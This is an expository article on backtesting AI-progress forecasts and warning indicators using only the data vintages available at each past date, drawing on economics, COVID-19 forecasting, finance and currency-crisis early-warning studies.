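# Backtesting AI forecasts and warning indicators with the data available at each past date

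## What it means to test a forecast with only the data of its time

A backtest applies a forecasting method to the past to see how well it would have done. Banks backtest their risk models, oceanographers run "hindcasts" of past waves, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers began to backtest forecasts of AI progress. The same procedure can test a warning indicator, which is a quantity people watch because they expect it to change before something important happens. But whoever runs the test already knows a lot about what happened next. Statistical agencies and AI evaluators also correct and extend their records for years, so a table downloaded today differs from the one a forecaster had. A method can therefore look good because of information that nobody had when the forecast would have been useful.

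Suppose an analyst in late 2026 wants to know whether anyone could have predicted the jump in AI capabilities in September 2024. That month OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. She measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines models' scores on many tests into a single scale. According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older kind. She chooses 1 June 2024 as her forecast date, downloads the ECI table, deletes every model released after that date and checks whether the remaining data would have triggered a warning.

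The answer depends on which copy she downloads. The table behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates from about the end of 2025. In it the best score creeps from 125.8 in March 2023 to 127.3 in early April 2024, then climbs to 132.3 by 24 May, the date it gives for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Five points in six weeks, after a point and a half in thirteen months, would trip almost any alarm. In its 2026 table Epoch AI lists two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one from May at 127.2 and one from September at 132.7. The best score on 1 June is now GPT-4o's 128.8, and there is very little to see. (The older table had probably filed the September model's results under a May date.)

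She can't answer her question from either copy, because neither existed on 1 June 2024. Epoch AI launched the index in 2025 and fixed its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so a forecaster in 2024 could not have used this scale.

### What the numbers measure

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that evaluators use to compare models. For example, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* consists of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, ranging from undergraduate to research level. Epoch AI reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score near the maximum and their scores no longer distinguish them.

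A score measures a model together with the setup used to run it. The *scaffold* is the software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing budget. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes its process in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set of tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set.

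*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Large recent models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute is an input to AI progress, so it is a natural candidate for an indicator, but outsiders usually have to estimate it. A commenter on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* pointed out that FLOP data are much scarcer for closed models.

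METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is estimated to succeed half the time. A two-hour time horizon therefore describes how hard a task the model can manage; the model itself may finish in minutes. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), with 170 tasks, and now uses about 230. For each model it fits a curve, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out in full:

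$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log H - \log d)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$d$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task, $p$ is the model's chance of success, $\beta$ controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and $H$ is the time horizon. When $d = H$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half. The estimate becomes less reliable once a model can do nearly every task in the set, and since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say that capabilities are getting harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

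Epoch AI created the *ECI* to address benchmark saturation. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every AI model together, using AI models tested on several benchmarks to link those benchmarks. An AI model scores higher if it does well on harder benchmarks. Because all the estimates are fitted together, a new benchmark or batch of results can change the scores of AI models that haven't changed in years. Epoch AI adds benchmarks often. The index started with nearly 40, had 41 in June 2026, and had 59, covering 264 AI models, in the September list in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

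### Terms and notation

The *forecast origin* is the past date from which a forecast is made, and the forecast can use only what was known by then. The *horizon* is the time between the origin and the date being forecast, and is unrelated to METR's time horizon. The *indicator* is the quantity an analyst watches for warning, and the *target* is the later event or value it is meant to predict. In the analyst's case, the origin is 1 June 2024, the horizon is three and a half months, the indicator is the trend in the best ECI score, and the target is the September jump.

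A *vintage* is a dataset as it stood on a given date, before later additions and corrections. The word comes from economics, where *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2000) assembled quarterly snapshots of the main American statistics. *Final data* means the dataset as it stands today, with all revisions made so far, and it will change again as more revisions are made. *Leakage* is any route by which information from after the origin enters the forecast.

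Write $t$ for the origin, $h$ for the horizon and $V_t$ for the vintage of date $t$. A forecast $\hat{y}$ for date $t+h$ then has to satisfy

$$\hat{y}_{t+h \mid t} = f_t(V_t)$$

The method $f$ also has a subscript, because its coefficients and the reasons for choosing it must come from $V_t$ too. Every number in a data table has two dates, the date it describes and the date someone published it. Most tables show only the first, so deleting the later rows from today's table does not produce $V_t$. For example, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, but METR's log lists the model's time horizon under 3 February 2026. The vintage for a forecast made on 1 January 2026 therefore includes the release but not the measurement.

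The outcome $y_{t+h}$ does come from after the origin, because the tester needs it to compute the error $y_{t+h} - \hat{y}_{t+h \mid t}$. But outcomes also have vintages, and the tester has to state which one they used. In Epoch AI's older table, o1-mini beat the previous best score by 4.1 points, while in the 2026 table the margin was 6.6, so a forecast of a five-point jump would be too high by the older table and too low by the newer one.

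### How later information gets in

Corrections are the most innocent way for later information to enter a backtest. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that a new version on 12 June corrected 135 problems across all tiers and dropped 12. For models with only old scores, the ECI now compensates for the errors, which no forecaster in 2025 could have done. Because 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 were faulty, the highest possible score was 57%, so the index counts an old score of 20% as about 35%.

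Corrections to past data distort a trend mainly when they affect some models more than others. On 3 March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, and the fix cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less. A larger revision that January, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), lowered the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. With that revision, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A backtest that uses the revised series therefore gives the past forecaster a steeper curve than the one METR had published at the time.

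*Backfill* means adding a value for an earlier date after that date has passed. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* extends the ECI back to December 2021, with a warning about high uncertainty. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces a notice that Epoch AI had run the corrected benchmark on "a selection of notable models". Even if every backfilled score is accurate, the choice of models reveals information from after that date, because evaluators tend to go back to the models that turned out to matter. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models in January 2026. It skipped some because they were no longer available and others because they had been far from the frontier at release.

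Training compute estimates can bring later information into a backtest in much the same way. An outsider makes a rough estimate when a model is released, and the database overwrites it when the developer or a leak provides a better figure. The relation between compute and capability will look tighter in the revised data than it could have looked on the forecast date. If the later estimate draws on how well the model performed, the backtest becomes partly circular, because the indicator then includes information about the outcome it is supposed to predict.

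Restricting a backtest to the data of its time does not correct for choosing an indicator because it is already known to work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examines four measures of progress and finds strong evidence of a speed-up in three. An analyst who has read this and picks her indicator from those three has used knowledge from after the forecast date, even if all her data was available in that form at the time. She may do this without noticing, because people who work on AI forecasting in 2026 know roughly which trends changed and when.

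The person who judges whether a warning came true also knows the outcome. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration of the ECI to April 2024 and that of METR's time horizon to October 2024. In a later one, it split the data at the September 2024 release of the reasoning models. An alarm in July 2024 would be three months late by the first date and two or three months early by the others. A sympathetic judge can nearly always find a definition under which the alarm was useful. A language model used as the judge has the same problem if its training data extend past the event.

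### Four tests, from the loosest to the strictest

An *in-sample fit* uses all the data, including data from the period the method is supposed to predict. Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year comes from this kind of fit. An in-sample fit describes what happened and can rule out a method that fails to match even the data used to build it, but it cannot show that anyone could have forecast the change. *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time* (Croushore, 2025) reports that a bias in predictions of American corporate profits was clear in-sample but difficult to correct for out-of-sample, because it varied over time.

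Held-out data tests a forecast only if it comes from later than the data used to fit it. METR compares versions of its time-horizon curve by refitting each one without a whole family of similar tasks and then predicting the results on that family. This is a sensible way to prevent leakage between near-duplicate tasks, but it doesn't test predictions about next year's models, because it never uses only earlier data to predict later results.

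In a *pseudo-out-of-sample test*, the tester fits the method on data up to a past origin and scores it on later data, usually repeating this from a series of origins (a *rolling-origin evaluation*). The common version uses final data, so at each origin $t$ she takes the rows of today's vintage dated up to $t$ in place of $V_t$. This takes little work and exposes methods that fit the past but forecast poorly, such as a curve with too many parameters, which will usually fit closely and extrapolate badly. The test can't show how the method would have performed with the errors and gaps in the data of the time, and methods may rank differently on that data. Pfarrhofer (2020), in *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions*, found that the ranking of economic models changed when they were tested on vintages.

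Running the same test on vintages means replacing the whole table at each forecast origin with the data available then. *Real-Time Vintages*, a guide to the macroforecast forecasting software, gives the example of a model fitted in March 2010 to the March 2010 snapshot. Economists often call this a real-time test and reserve "pseudo-out-of-sample" for the version that uses final data. A real-time test excludes corrections, backfill and later compute estimates, so it comes as close as a backtest can to showing what a given method would have forecast. Hindsight can still influence the choice of indicator and the judging of the forecasts, because the tester knows what happened. The test also needs vintages, and the ECI has none before 2025. For a real-time test at June 2024, an analyst would have to build a cruder index from the benchmark scores published by then.

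Only a *forecast registered before the outcome*, along with the rule for scoring it, keeps hindsight out completely. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, traders have been betting on *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* Under the question's terms, if Epoch AI changes its method, the official scores at the end of the year count, and the person who settles the question may adjust them for comparability or declare the result ambiguous. That provision became relevant on 4 November, when Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian method while the question was still open. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, defends the change as giving better-justified uncertainty estimates. A week after the switch, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

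Registering forecasts and waiting for the outcomes is a stricter test, but it is slow. A year's wait yields one outcome, which a poor method may predict correctly by luck. It also tests only the forecasts people recorded in advance, and nobody can now register a forecast for 2024. A backtest can try a new method on a dozen past forecast dates in an afternoon, once someone has rebuilt the data as it stood on each date.

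## What revised data did to forecasts in economics and epidemiology

Economists have measured how much better a method looks with revised data by running it once on the data available at the time and again on the final data. Their best-known case is the *output gap*, the percentage by which an economy's output is above or below its trend. Central banks need the current quarter's gap when they set policy. But nobody can observe the trend directly, so every figure for the gap is an estimate that can change for years afterwards.

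### Two reasons the output gap changes later

Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, estimated the American gap for every quarter from 1966 to 1997 with eight standard methods. The simplest is to draw a straight line through the logarithm of output and take the distance from the line as the gap. The most elaborate fit equations for the trend, the business cycle and inflation together. They applied each method in three ways:

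- For the *final* estimate $F_t$, they fitted the trend to the whole of the latest vintage, from early 2000, and read off the gap in quarter $t$.
- For the *real-time* estimate $R_t$, they went back to the first vintage that contained quarter $t$, fitted the trend to that, and took the last point.
- For the *quasi-real* estimate $Q_t$, they took the 2000 vintage, deleted every quarter after $t$, fitted the trend to what remained, and again took the last point.

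The real-time and quasi-real estimates cover the same quarters, so any difference between them comes from revisions to the published figures. The final estimates use the same figures as the quasi-real ones but add later quarters, so any difference between those two comes from what the later quarters show about the trend. The total revision from real-time to final is the sum of these two differences.

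$$F_t - R_t = \underbrace{(F_t - Q_t)}_{\text{hindsight}} + \underbrace{(Q_t - R_t)}_{\text{data revision}}$$

A pseudo-out-of-sample test on final data uses $Q_t$, and a test on vintages uses $R_t$. The table gives the results for the four simpler methods, as percentages of output except in the last column. The revisions are root mean squares, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large revisions, so the two parts don't add up to the total.

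| Method | Standard deviation of the final gap | Total revision | From hindsight | From data revision | Real-time gap had the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.87 | 5.12 | 4.34 | 1.44 | 49% |
| Straight line with a bend in 1973 | 2.58 | 1.78 | 1.51 | 1.10 | 22% |
| Quadratic curve | 2.72 | 2.91 | 2.63 | 1.06 | 35% |
| Hodrick–Prescott filter (a smoothing method) | 1.65 | 1.83 | 1.60 | 0.66 | 41% |

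The revisions were about as large as the gap, and most of them came from hindsight. The other four methods did no better on the whole. Data revision came close to the size of the total revision in only one of the eight methods, a model with very unstable coefficients.

A trend is hardest to estimate at its latest point because there are data on only one side of it. After several weak quarters, an economist needs later data to tell whether output has fallen below its trend or the trend itself has slowed. At the bottom of the 1975 recession, the straight-line method showed an extreme slump in real time. Applied to the 2000 vintage, the same method puts the economy roughly at its trend in that quarter, because growth stayed slower afterwards and made the fitted line less steep. The errors were also badly timed, since around the peaks of business cycles all eight methods put the output gap too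 low in real time, seven of them by more than 1.5 points on average.

Two of the models add inflation to an earlier model that uses output alone, on the reasoning that a positive output gap pushes prices up. Adding inflation increased the total revision in both cases. For one pair of models, it rose from 2.78 points to 3.97 because the extra coefficients were hard to estimate from the data available at the time.

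A tester can therefore use the right data vintage for every forecast origin and still let most of the hindsight back in, by fitting the trend to the whole record or by using a break that nobody had yet recognized. Orphanides and van Norden allowed the method with a trend break in 1973 to use that break only from 1977 onwards, because they judged that an economist could not reasonably have introduced it earlier. A backtest of AI progress that splits its trend at September 2024 needs a similar rule about when a forecaster could have known to split it.

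A backtest that uses only the data available at the time may also show that the indicator was never very useful. Orphanides and van Norden conclude that real-time estimates of the output gap would stay unreliable even if the published data improved. The analyst from the previous section has the same problem with her June 2024 forecast origin. Even if the five-point rise in six weeks had been accurate, she could not have known whether it was a new trend or a blip.

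### When vintages matter for a forecast

This comparison was possible because Dean Croushore and Tom Stark, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, had already reconstructed the data vintages. *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* describes the work, which took eight years and many student interns. For each quarter since November 1965, they wanted the data as a reader would have found them on the 15th of the quarter's middle month. Dating the figures was harder than entering them, because publications often printed a revised number without recording when it had become available. Croushore and Stark had to work out each date and included only figures they knew were available by the cutoff. The bank later had to correct the reconstruction itself. Its *Changes to the Real-Time Data Set* lists three erroneous observations on corporate profits that it deleted in September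 2000.

Some revisions are large. *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (Stark and Croushore, 2001) tracks estimates of annualized US output growth for the first quarter of 1977. The first published estimate was 5.2%. It had been revised to 9.6% by February 1981 and to 5.0% by May 2000.

Croushore and Stark found that a simple model forecast growth about as accurately with the data available at the time (vintages) as with the final data, though they had expected the final data to give better forecasts. The model predicts growth from growth in the previous four quarters, and they refitted it every quarter from 1965 to forecast average growth over the following year. The root-mean-square error was 2.38 percentage points with vintages and 2.40 with final data. An earlier version, *Does Data Vintage Matter for Forecasting?* (Croushore and Stark, 1999), compared three models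 of increasing sophistication and found that they ranked in the same order on both kinds of data.

This near-tie is evidence against rebuilding vintages for every purpose. Forecasts of growth from past growth have such large errors that data revisions make little difference. But the near-tie holds only over three decades. Over separate five-year spans, the two sets of errors differed by about 0.2 points, with vintages giving smaller errors in some spans and final data in others. The five-year results are more relevant to AI capabilities, since most of those records are closer to five years long than to thirty.

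The choice of outcome data affected the error more than the choice of input data did. When Croushore and Stark scored the vintage forecasts against the 1999 growth figures, the error was 2.38. It rose to 2.67 when they used the growth figures available a year after the forecast period.

Inflation came out differently. Stark and Croushore found an error of 1.73 points for one-quarter forecasts made on vintages and 1.35 for forecasts made on the latest data, and the latest data gave the lower error in every sub-period. (These two figures also use different outcome data, so not all of the gap comes from the inputs. With the same outcome data for both, the latest data still had the advantage.) They explain the contrast with a model in which the forecast depends on the two previous values. If revisions change those values by $r_{t-1}$ and $r_{t-2}$, the forecast changes by

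$$\Delta \hat{y}_t = \phi_1 r_{t-1} + \phi_2 r_{t-2}$$

where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the weights the model puts on the past. Inflation moves slowly, so its recent values are a good guide to the next one, the weights are large, and revisions pass almost straight into the forecast. Growth is more erratic and its weights are small. By this logic AI forecasts should resemble inflation forecasts, since the best score on a benchmark stands until a better model arrives and any forecast of the next record starts from it.

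Even growth forecasts could change a lot when revisions were unusually large. Stark and Croushore forecast growth for the last quarter of 1975 by fitting the same type of model to the same span of history in every available vintage, and the forecasts ranged from 4.89% to 10.68%. The number of past quarters in the model, set by a standard statistical rule, also depended on the vintage.

They illustrate the danger with an invented analyst, Frank Forecaster. Frank finds a published record of one-quarter forecasts for 1975 to 1979, with errors of 4.85 points for growth and 1.90 for inflation. He builds his own model on the data of August 1999, tests it over the same years and gets errors of 4.36 and 1.53. He concludes that his model is better, then learns that the published forecasts came from the same model, run on the data available at the time. Anyone who tests a new method for forecasting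 AI progress on today's data and compares the results with predictions people made in 2023 could make the same mistake.

A warning indicator can lose more accuracy than a growth model when tested with the data available at each past date, because it was selected for having worked. The American index of leading indicators combines series that tend to turn before the economy does. *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index* (Diebold and Rudebusch, 1991) tested the index in real time, which earlier evaluations had not done. According to McGuckin and Ozyildirim's summary, the index predicted industrial production on the revised historical data but not in real time. Stark and Croushore attribute this to the index's component series having been chosen after the fact. However, Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) later found that the index could forecast industrial production in real time.

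### Early signals of COVID-19 cases

During the pandemic, epidemiologists archived successive versions of their data as they came in, whereas Croushore and Stark had to reconstruct theirs afterward. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes a database, run from Carnegie Mellon University, with more than 170 daily series. The database records the issue date of every value and keeps the old values after a revision, so users can retrieve the data as of any past day. Many of the original sources kept no convenient record of their own revisions.

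*Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* (McDonald, Bien and colleagues, 2021) used this database to test five possible early signals. Three came from medical insurance claims, one from a Facebook survey that asked people whether they knew someone nearby who was sick, and one from Google searches about loss of smell or taste. The researchers chose these signals because people usually search, feel ill or see a doctor before a positive test enters the official count.

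Their baseline model predicted a region's case rate from its current rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier. For every day from June to December 2020, they refitted it on the previous 21 days of data, using the version available that day, and forecast one to three weeks ahead in 306 American hospital regions. They then added one indicator at a time. Because the baseline already includes past cases, an indicator can improve the forecasts only by adding information that those cases lack, which is a much harder test than correlating with cases.

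All five indicators improved the forecasts on average, though one barely did. McDonald and colleagues call the gains modest. To check whether the gains came only from the extra terms stabilizing the model, they replaced the indicators with random noise, and the gains disappeared.

Repeating the whole analysis on finalized data made accuracy look up to 10% better than it had really been. That is a large difference here, because the best models beat a forecast of no change by only about 20%, and by about 10% at three weeks. The ranking of the indicators also changed. Two of the claims series measure the share of outpatient visits for COVID-like symptoms, using different sets of insurers' records. They performed almost equally well on finalized data, but only one kept its advantage over the baseline on the data available at the time. The other did no better than the baseline because its recent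 values changed more as late claims arrived. An agency that used finalized data to choose between them could easily have chosen the wrong one.

The indicators improved forecasts most when cases were flat or falling. When cases were rising, which is when a health department most wants a warning, several of them made the forecasts worse. McDonald and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that the indicators led cases more clearly when cases were falling than when they were rising.

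Google searches were the only indicator that beat the baseline on average during upswings. They were also the only indicator not tested entirely on the data available at each forecast date. Google began publishing the series in September 2020 and issued it at least a week late for the rest of the year, but the test used final values with no delay. McDonald and colleagues argue that Google had no reason to revise the series and could have published it faster. That is a fair argument about what search data could offer, but a forecaster in 2020 would not have had those numbers in time. This makes the result for Google searches during upswings the least secure in the study.

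### A study that used final data on purpose

In *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, Reich, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether case counts help predict hospital admissions in California and Massachusetts. They trained and scored every model on data downloaded on 26 July 2022, rather than on the data available at each forecast date. They knew that revisions affect forecasts, but they wanted to compare the models in an idealized setting, as if the final figures had been available immediately.

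Case counts brought no consistent improvement even with the advantage of final data, and Reich and colleagues infer that they would have been even harder to use in real time. Final data can support a negative finding like this with much less work than a set of vintages requires, though they could not have supported a positive one. Even the negative inference needs some care, because the rival model, which used only past admissions, also used final data. If admissions had been revised more heavily than cases, cases might have looked more useful on vintages.

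The effect of including case data varied widely around the average. On 12 July 2021, as the Delta wave began in California, the model that used cases by test date forecast 699 admissions for 9 August, and the model without cases forecast 458. The true number was 976, so including cases helped. On 3 January 2022, near the Omicron peak in Massachusetts, the same type of model forecast 1,559 admissions for the end of the month, and the model without cases forecast 441. The true number was 198. Over one 15-week period that winter, the test-date model was the most accurate in all but two weeks, but its errors in those two weeks were large enough to worsen its overall score.

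Reich and colleagues also admit that they reselected their models after a first look at the test results. They had originally chosen the models on forecasts made up to June 2021 and set aside the following year as a test. The first look revealed that states had begun to report zero cases on weekends and holidays, which threw off models chosen when zeros were rare. They changed how they smoothed the data, reran the earlier period and selected the models again. They argue that a forecaster working at the time might well have noticed the zeros and done the same, but concede that the change may have fitted the models to the test year.

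## Fixing the indicator before looking at the held-out episodes

Reich and colleagues reselected their models after a first look at the test results, and readers can judge that decision because the study describes the original plan. A backtest of a warning indicator needs a similar record, written before the analyst looks at how the indicator behaved in the *held-out episodes*, which are past stretches of AI progress that she uses only to test the indicator and not to design it. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) recommends declaring the plan in advance for predictive models in general, because choices that depend on the data can invalidate a performance estimate. Readers can then see what the researchers planned and what they decided later, and can learn about failed tests that would otherwise have gone unpublished.

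### What to write down

The plan should be specific enough that two people following it would compute the same warnings and count the same successes. The table gives an example plan, with illustrative numbers, for an indicator built on benchmark scores. The indicator measures progress in doublings of the odds of success, so that gains near the top of a benchmark's scale still count. A model that gets 50% of a benchmark right has odds of 1 to 1, and one that gets 80% right has odds of 4 to 1, two doublings higher.

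| Item | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Data source | Scores that developers or evaluators had published by the first day of each month, on every benchmark that had been public for a year and had scores from at least three developers |
| Formula | For each benchmark, the number of doublings in the best odds over the previous six months. The indicator is the median across benchmarks |
| Warning threshold | A reading higher than 90% of the readings in the design period |
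| Target | The release of a model that at least doubles the previous best odds on at least half of the benchmarks |
| Lead time | A warning counts if it comes at least one month and less than seven months before the release |
| Design period | Readings from January 2020 to June 2023 |
| Test period | Readings from January 2024 to December 2025 |
| Scoring rule | Releases caught, releases missed and false alarms, compared with the same series of warnings shifted by a random number of months |
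| Missing data | A benchmark with no new scores keeps its old best. It leaves the list once the best score passes 95%. If fewer than four benchmarks remain, the month has no reading and counts as no warning |

The specimen defines both the benchmarks and the target by rules instead of lists. An analyst who listed benchmarks by name in 2026 would probably pick the ones that turned out to matter, including some that did not exist at the earlier dates. The rule for the target means she can't name September 2024 as an episode and then look for something that moved in the months before. Any release that meets the definition counts, whether or not anyone remembers it. The test period covers two full years, including the quiet months, because otherwise she would miss most of the false alarms.

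The plan also leaves a six-month gap between the design period and the test period. Nobody could have known until July 2024 whether a warning in December 2023 was false, so a threshold tuned on that warning would use outcomes from the test period. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, applied the same reasoning to a model that predicted currency crises up to 24 months ahead. An analyst using it in April 1997 could have used only readings up to April 1995 to set its thresholds.

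A long lead time makes any indicator look better. In the specimen, six monthly readings fall within the lead time for each release. An indicator that flags one month in ten at random would flag at least one of the six with probability $1-0.9^6$, or about 47%. Doubling the lead time would raise this to 72%. Real warnings tend to come in runs, which lowers these chances. The scoring rule allows for that by shifting the whole series of warnings together.

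### How useless indicators pass

Suppose the record contains three past jumps in AI capabilities, and a useless indicator has a one in three chance of flagging each of them. The chance that it catches all three is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{27} \approx 3.7\%$$

For a single indicator chosen in advance, catching all three would be fairly good evidence. But if the analyst tries 20 independent useless indicators, the chance that at least one of them catches all three is

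$$1-\left(\tfrac{26}{27}\right)^{20} \approx 53\%$$

She can easily try 20 variants without feeling that she is searching, since five choices for the specimen's six-month look-back and four for its threshold already give her that many. These variants would overlap a lot and so give her fewer chances than 20 independent ones, but she could get more by also changing the benchmarks, the target or the lead time.

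Relaxing the scoring rule afterwards is even worse. If she decides that two out of three is enough, each useless indicator passes with probability 7/27, and the chance that at least one of the 20 will pass is more than 99%.

Now suppose she chooses among the 20 using only two of the episodes. There is a 91% chance that at least one indicator catches both. That indicator still has a one in three chance of catching the third episode, however many she tried. Holding out an episode therefore removes the advantage she gained by searching, provided the episode played no part in the choice. It is still a weak test, since a third of useless indicators pass it. With six episodes instead of three, only 1 useless indicator in 729 would catch them all, and trying 20 would raise the chance of a false success to 2.7%, but AI progress has not yet had many clearly separate episodes.

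### Backtest overfitting in finance

Investment researchers face this problem on a much larger scale because a computer can try millions of trading strategies on the same price history. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calculates how well the best of several worthless strategies will appear to perform. It uses the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above a risk-free investment divided by the standard deviation of those returns. A strategy with no skill has a true ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over one year varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A researcher who tries ten such strategies on a year of data can expect the best one to have a measured ratio of 1.57.

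For $N$ independent strategies and $y$ years of data, the expected best ratio stays below

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{y}}$$

Halving this bound takes four times as many years of data. With five years of data, trying 45 worthless strategies is enough to give an expected best ratio of 1. These figures are for investment returns, not alarms about AI, but the same trade-off between tries and data applies, and most AI capability records are only about five years long. In *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*, Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2018) also call limited data a crucial obstacle for investors using machine learning.

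Bailey and colleagues complain that analysts rarely report how many strategies they tried, so readers can't correct for it. An AI protocol should therefore require a log of every variant, including those the analyst abandoned after a glance at a chart. Held-out data gives less protection than it seems to, because the usual hold-out method ignores the number of tries. An analyst who keeps revising an indicator until it passes on the held-out data has in effect used that data to design it. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, call hold-out unreliable for investment backtests and propose a way to estimate how likely a backtest is to be overfit.

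Readers may also doubt a researcher's claim that she held out data she could see all along. Bailey and colleagues single out Leinweber and Sisk for avoiding this problem. The two researchers presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the next six months of data, which did not exist yet.

### What happened to crisis models specified in advance

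This kind of test has a longer record for currency crises. In the mid-1990s, several groups of economists built models to identify countries at risk of a sudden devaluation. In 1997, a crisis spread from Thailand across much of East Asia. Berg and Pattillo, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), took three models that others had proposed before 1997 and asked how useful they would have been to someone in late 1996.

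The most successful model was that of Graciela Kaminsky, Saul Lizondo and Carmen Reinhart. It follows 15 monthly series, such as exports and foreign currency reserves. Each series gives a signal when it passes a threshold, a percentile of that country's own history. The model sets each percentile to minimize the ratio of false signals to good ones. A signal is good if a crisis follows within 24 months. A later version combines the signals into a probability of crisis, giving more weight to the series with better records.

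Berg and Pattillo tested the model on 460 monthly readings from 23 countries, of which 122 preceded a crisis. With an alarm set at a probability of 50%, the model gave six alarms, five of them right, and missed 117 of the 122 pre-crisis readings. At 25%, it gave 83 alarms, 31 of them right, and caught a quarter of the pre-crisis readings. Someone who chose the cutoff after seeing these results could pick 50% and advertise that 83% of the alarms were right, or pick 25% and advertise that the model caught six times as many pre-crisis readings.

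The forecasts were better than guessing. A crisis followed 37% of alarms at the lower cutoff and 24% of readings with no alarm. But throughout 1996 the model's estimated risk was below 17% for Thailand and Indonesia, which were about to have crises, and above 30% for Brazil and the Philippines, which were not, by the model's definition of a crisis.

The other two models did no better than guesswork. One, by Jeffrey Sachs, Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco, had accounted for 69% of the variation in how badly 20 countries suffered after Mexico's crisis of December 1994. The best version that Berg and Pattillo could find accounted for 5% of the variation in countries' rankings in 1997. The other, by Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose, used annual data. Because the Asian devaluations came late in the year, its definition of a crisis recorded none in 1997, so Berg and Pattillo compared its predictions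 with the size of each country's devaluation instead. An AI protocol could fail in the same way if its target excluded an obviously important release. The analyst should then report the failure and label any replacement score as an addition.

The IMF began tracking models of this kind in 1999. It set written cutoffs of 15% for the Kaminsky model and 23% for one of its own. *International Financial Crises* (2003), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that about 80% of the alarms were false and that a crisis occurred in about 9% of the cases with no alarm. The alarms were still useful, because a crisis was roughly twice as likely after an alarm as without one. The models did reasonably well before Turkey's crisis but missed Argentina's in 2002.

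*Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) also found mixed results for the models the IMF had tracked. One long-horizon model did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on the other was unclear, and two short-horizon models from the private sector generally did poorly. These results are a reason to expect real but modest performance from AI indicators in a fair test, and to be suspicious of a perfect record on three episodes.

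Berg and Pattillo point out that governments or creditors might act on a warning in time to prevent a crisis, so a good system could stop working once it is public. Some false alarms may have been averted crises. A backtest avoids this problem when nobody was using the indicator at the time, but then it can't show how the indicator would perform once people rely on it.

### Leaving out one episode at a time

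With only a few episodes, an analyst may be reluctant to reserve any of them for a single test. In *leave-one-episode-out testing*, she sets the threshold and weights on all the episodes except one, tests the indicator on that one, and repeats this until she has left out every episode once. This can reveal whether the indicator's success depends on a single episode. But an indicator tested on 2023 may have a threshold set on 2024 and 2025. For a test that could have been run at the time, she can set the threshold and weights only on earlier episodes.

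She also knows all the episodes before she starts, including any she leaves out of the calculation. Tornell's later work on crises shows how much this can matter. In 1998 he published a modified version of the model he had built with Sachs and Velasco. When he fitted it only to the crises of 1994 and 1995, it predicted those of 1997 about as well as the Kaminsky model did. But he had made the modifications after 1997, and Berg and Pattillo found that the model failed without these apparently small changes. Matthieu Bussière and Christian Mulder then tried the modified model on the crises of 1998, and it did poorly. Berg and Pattillo conclude that a model is tested hard enough only on episodes that happen after it was designed.

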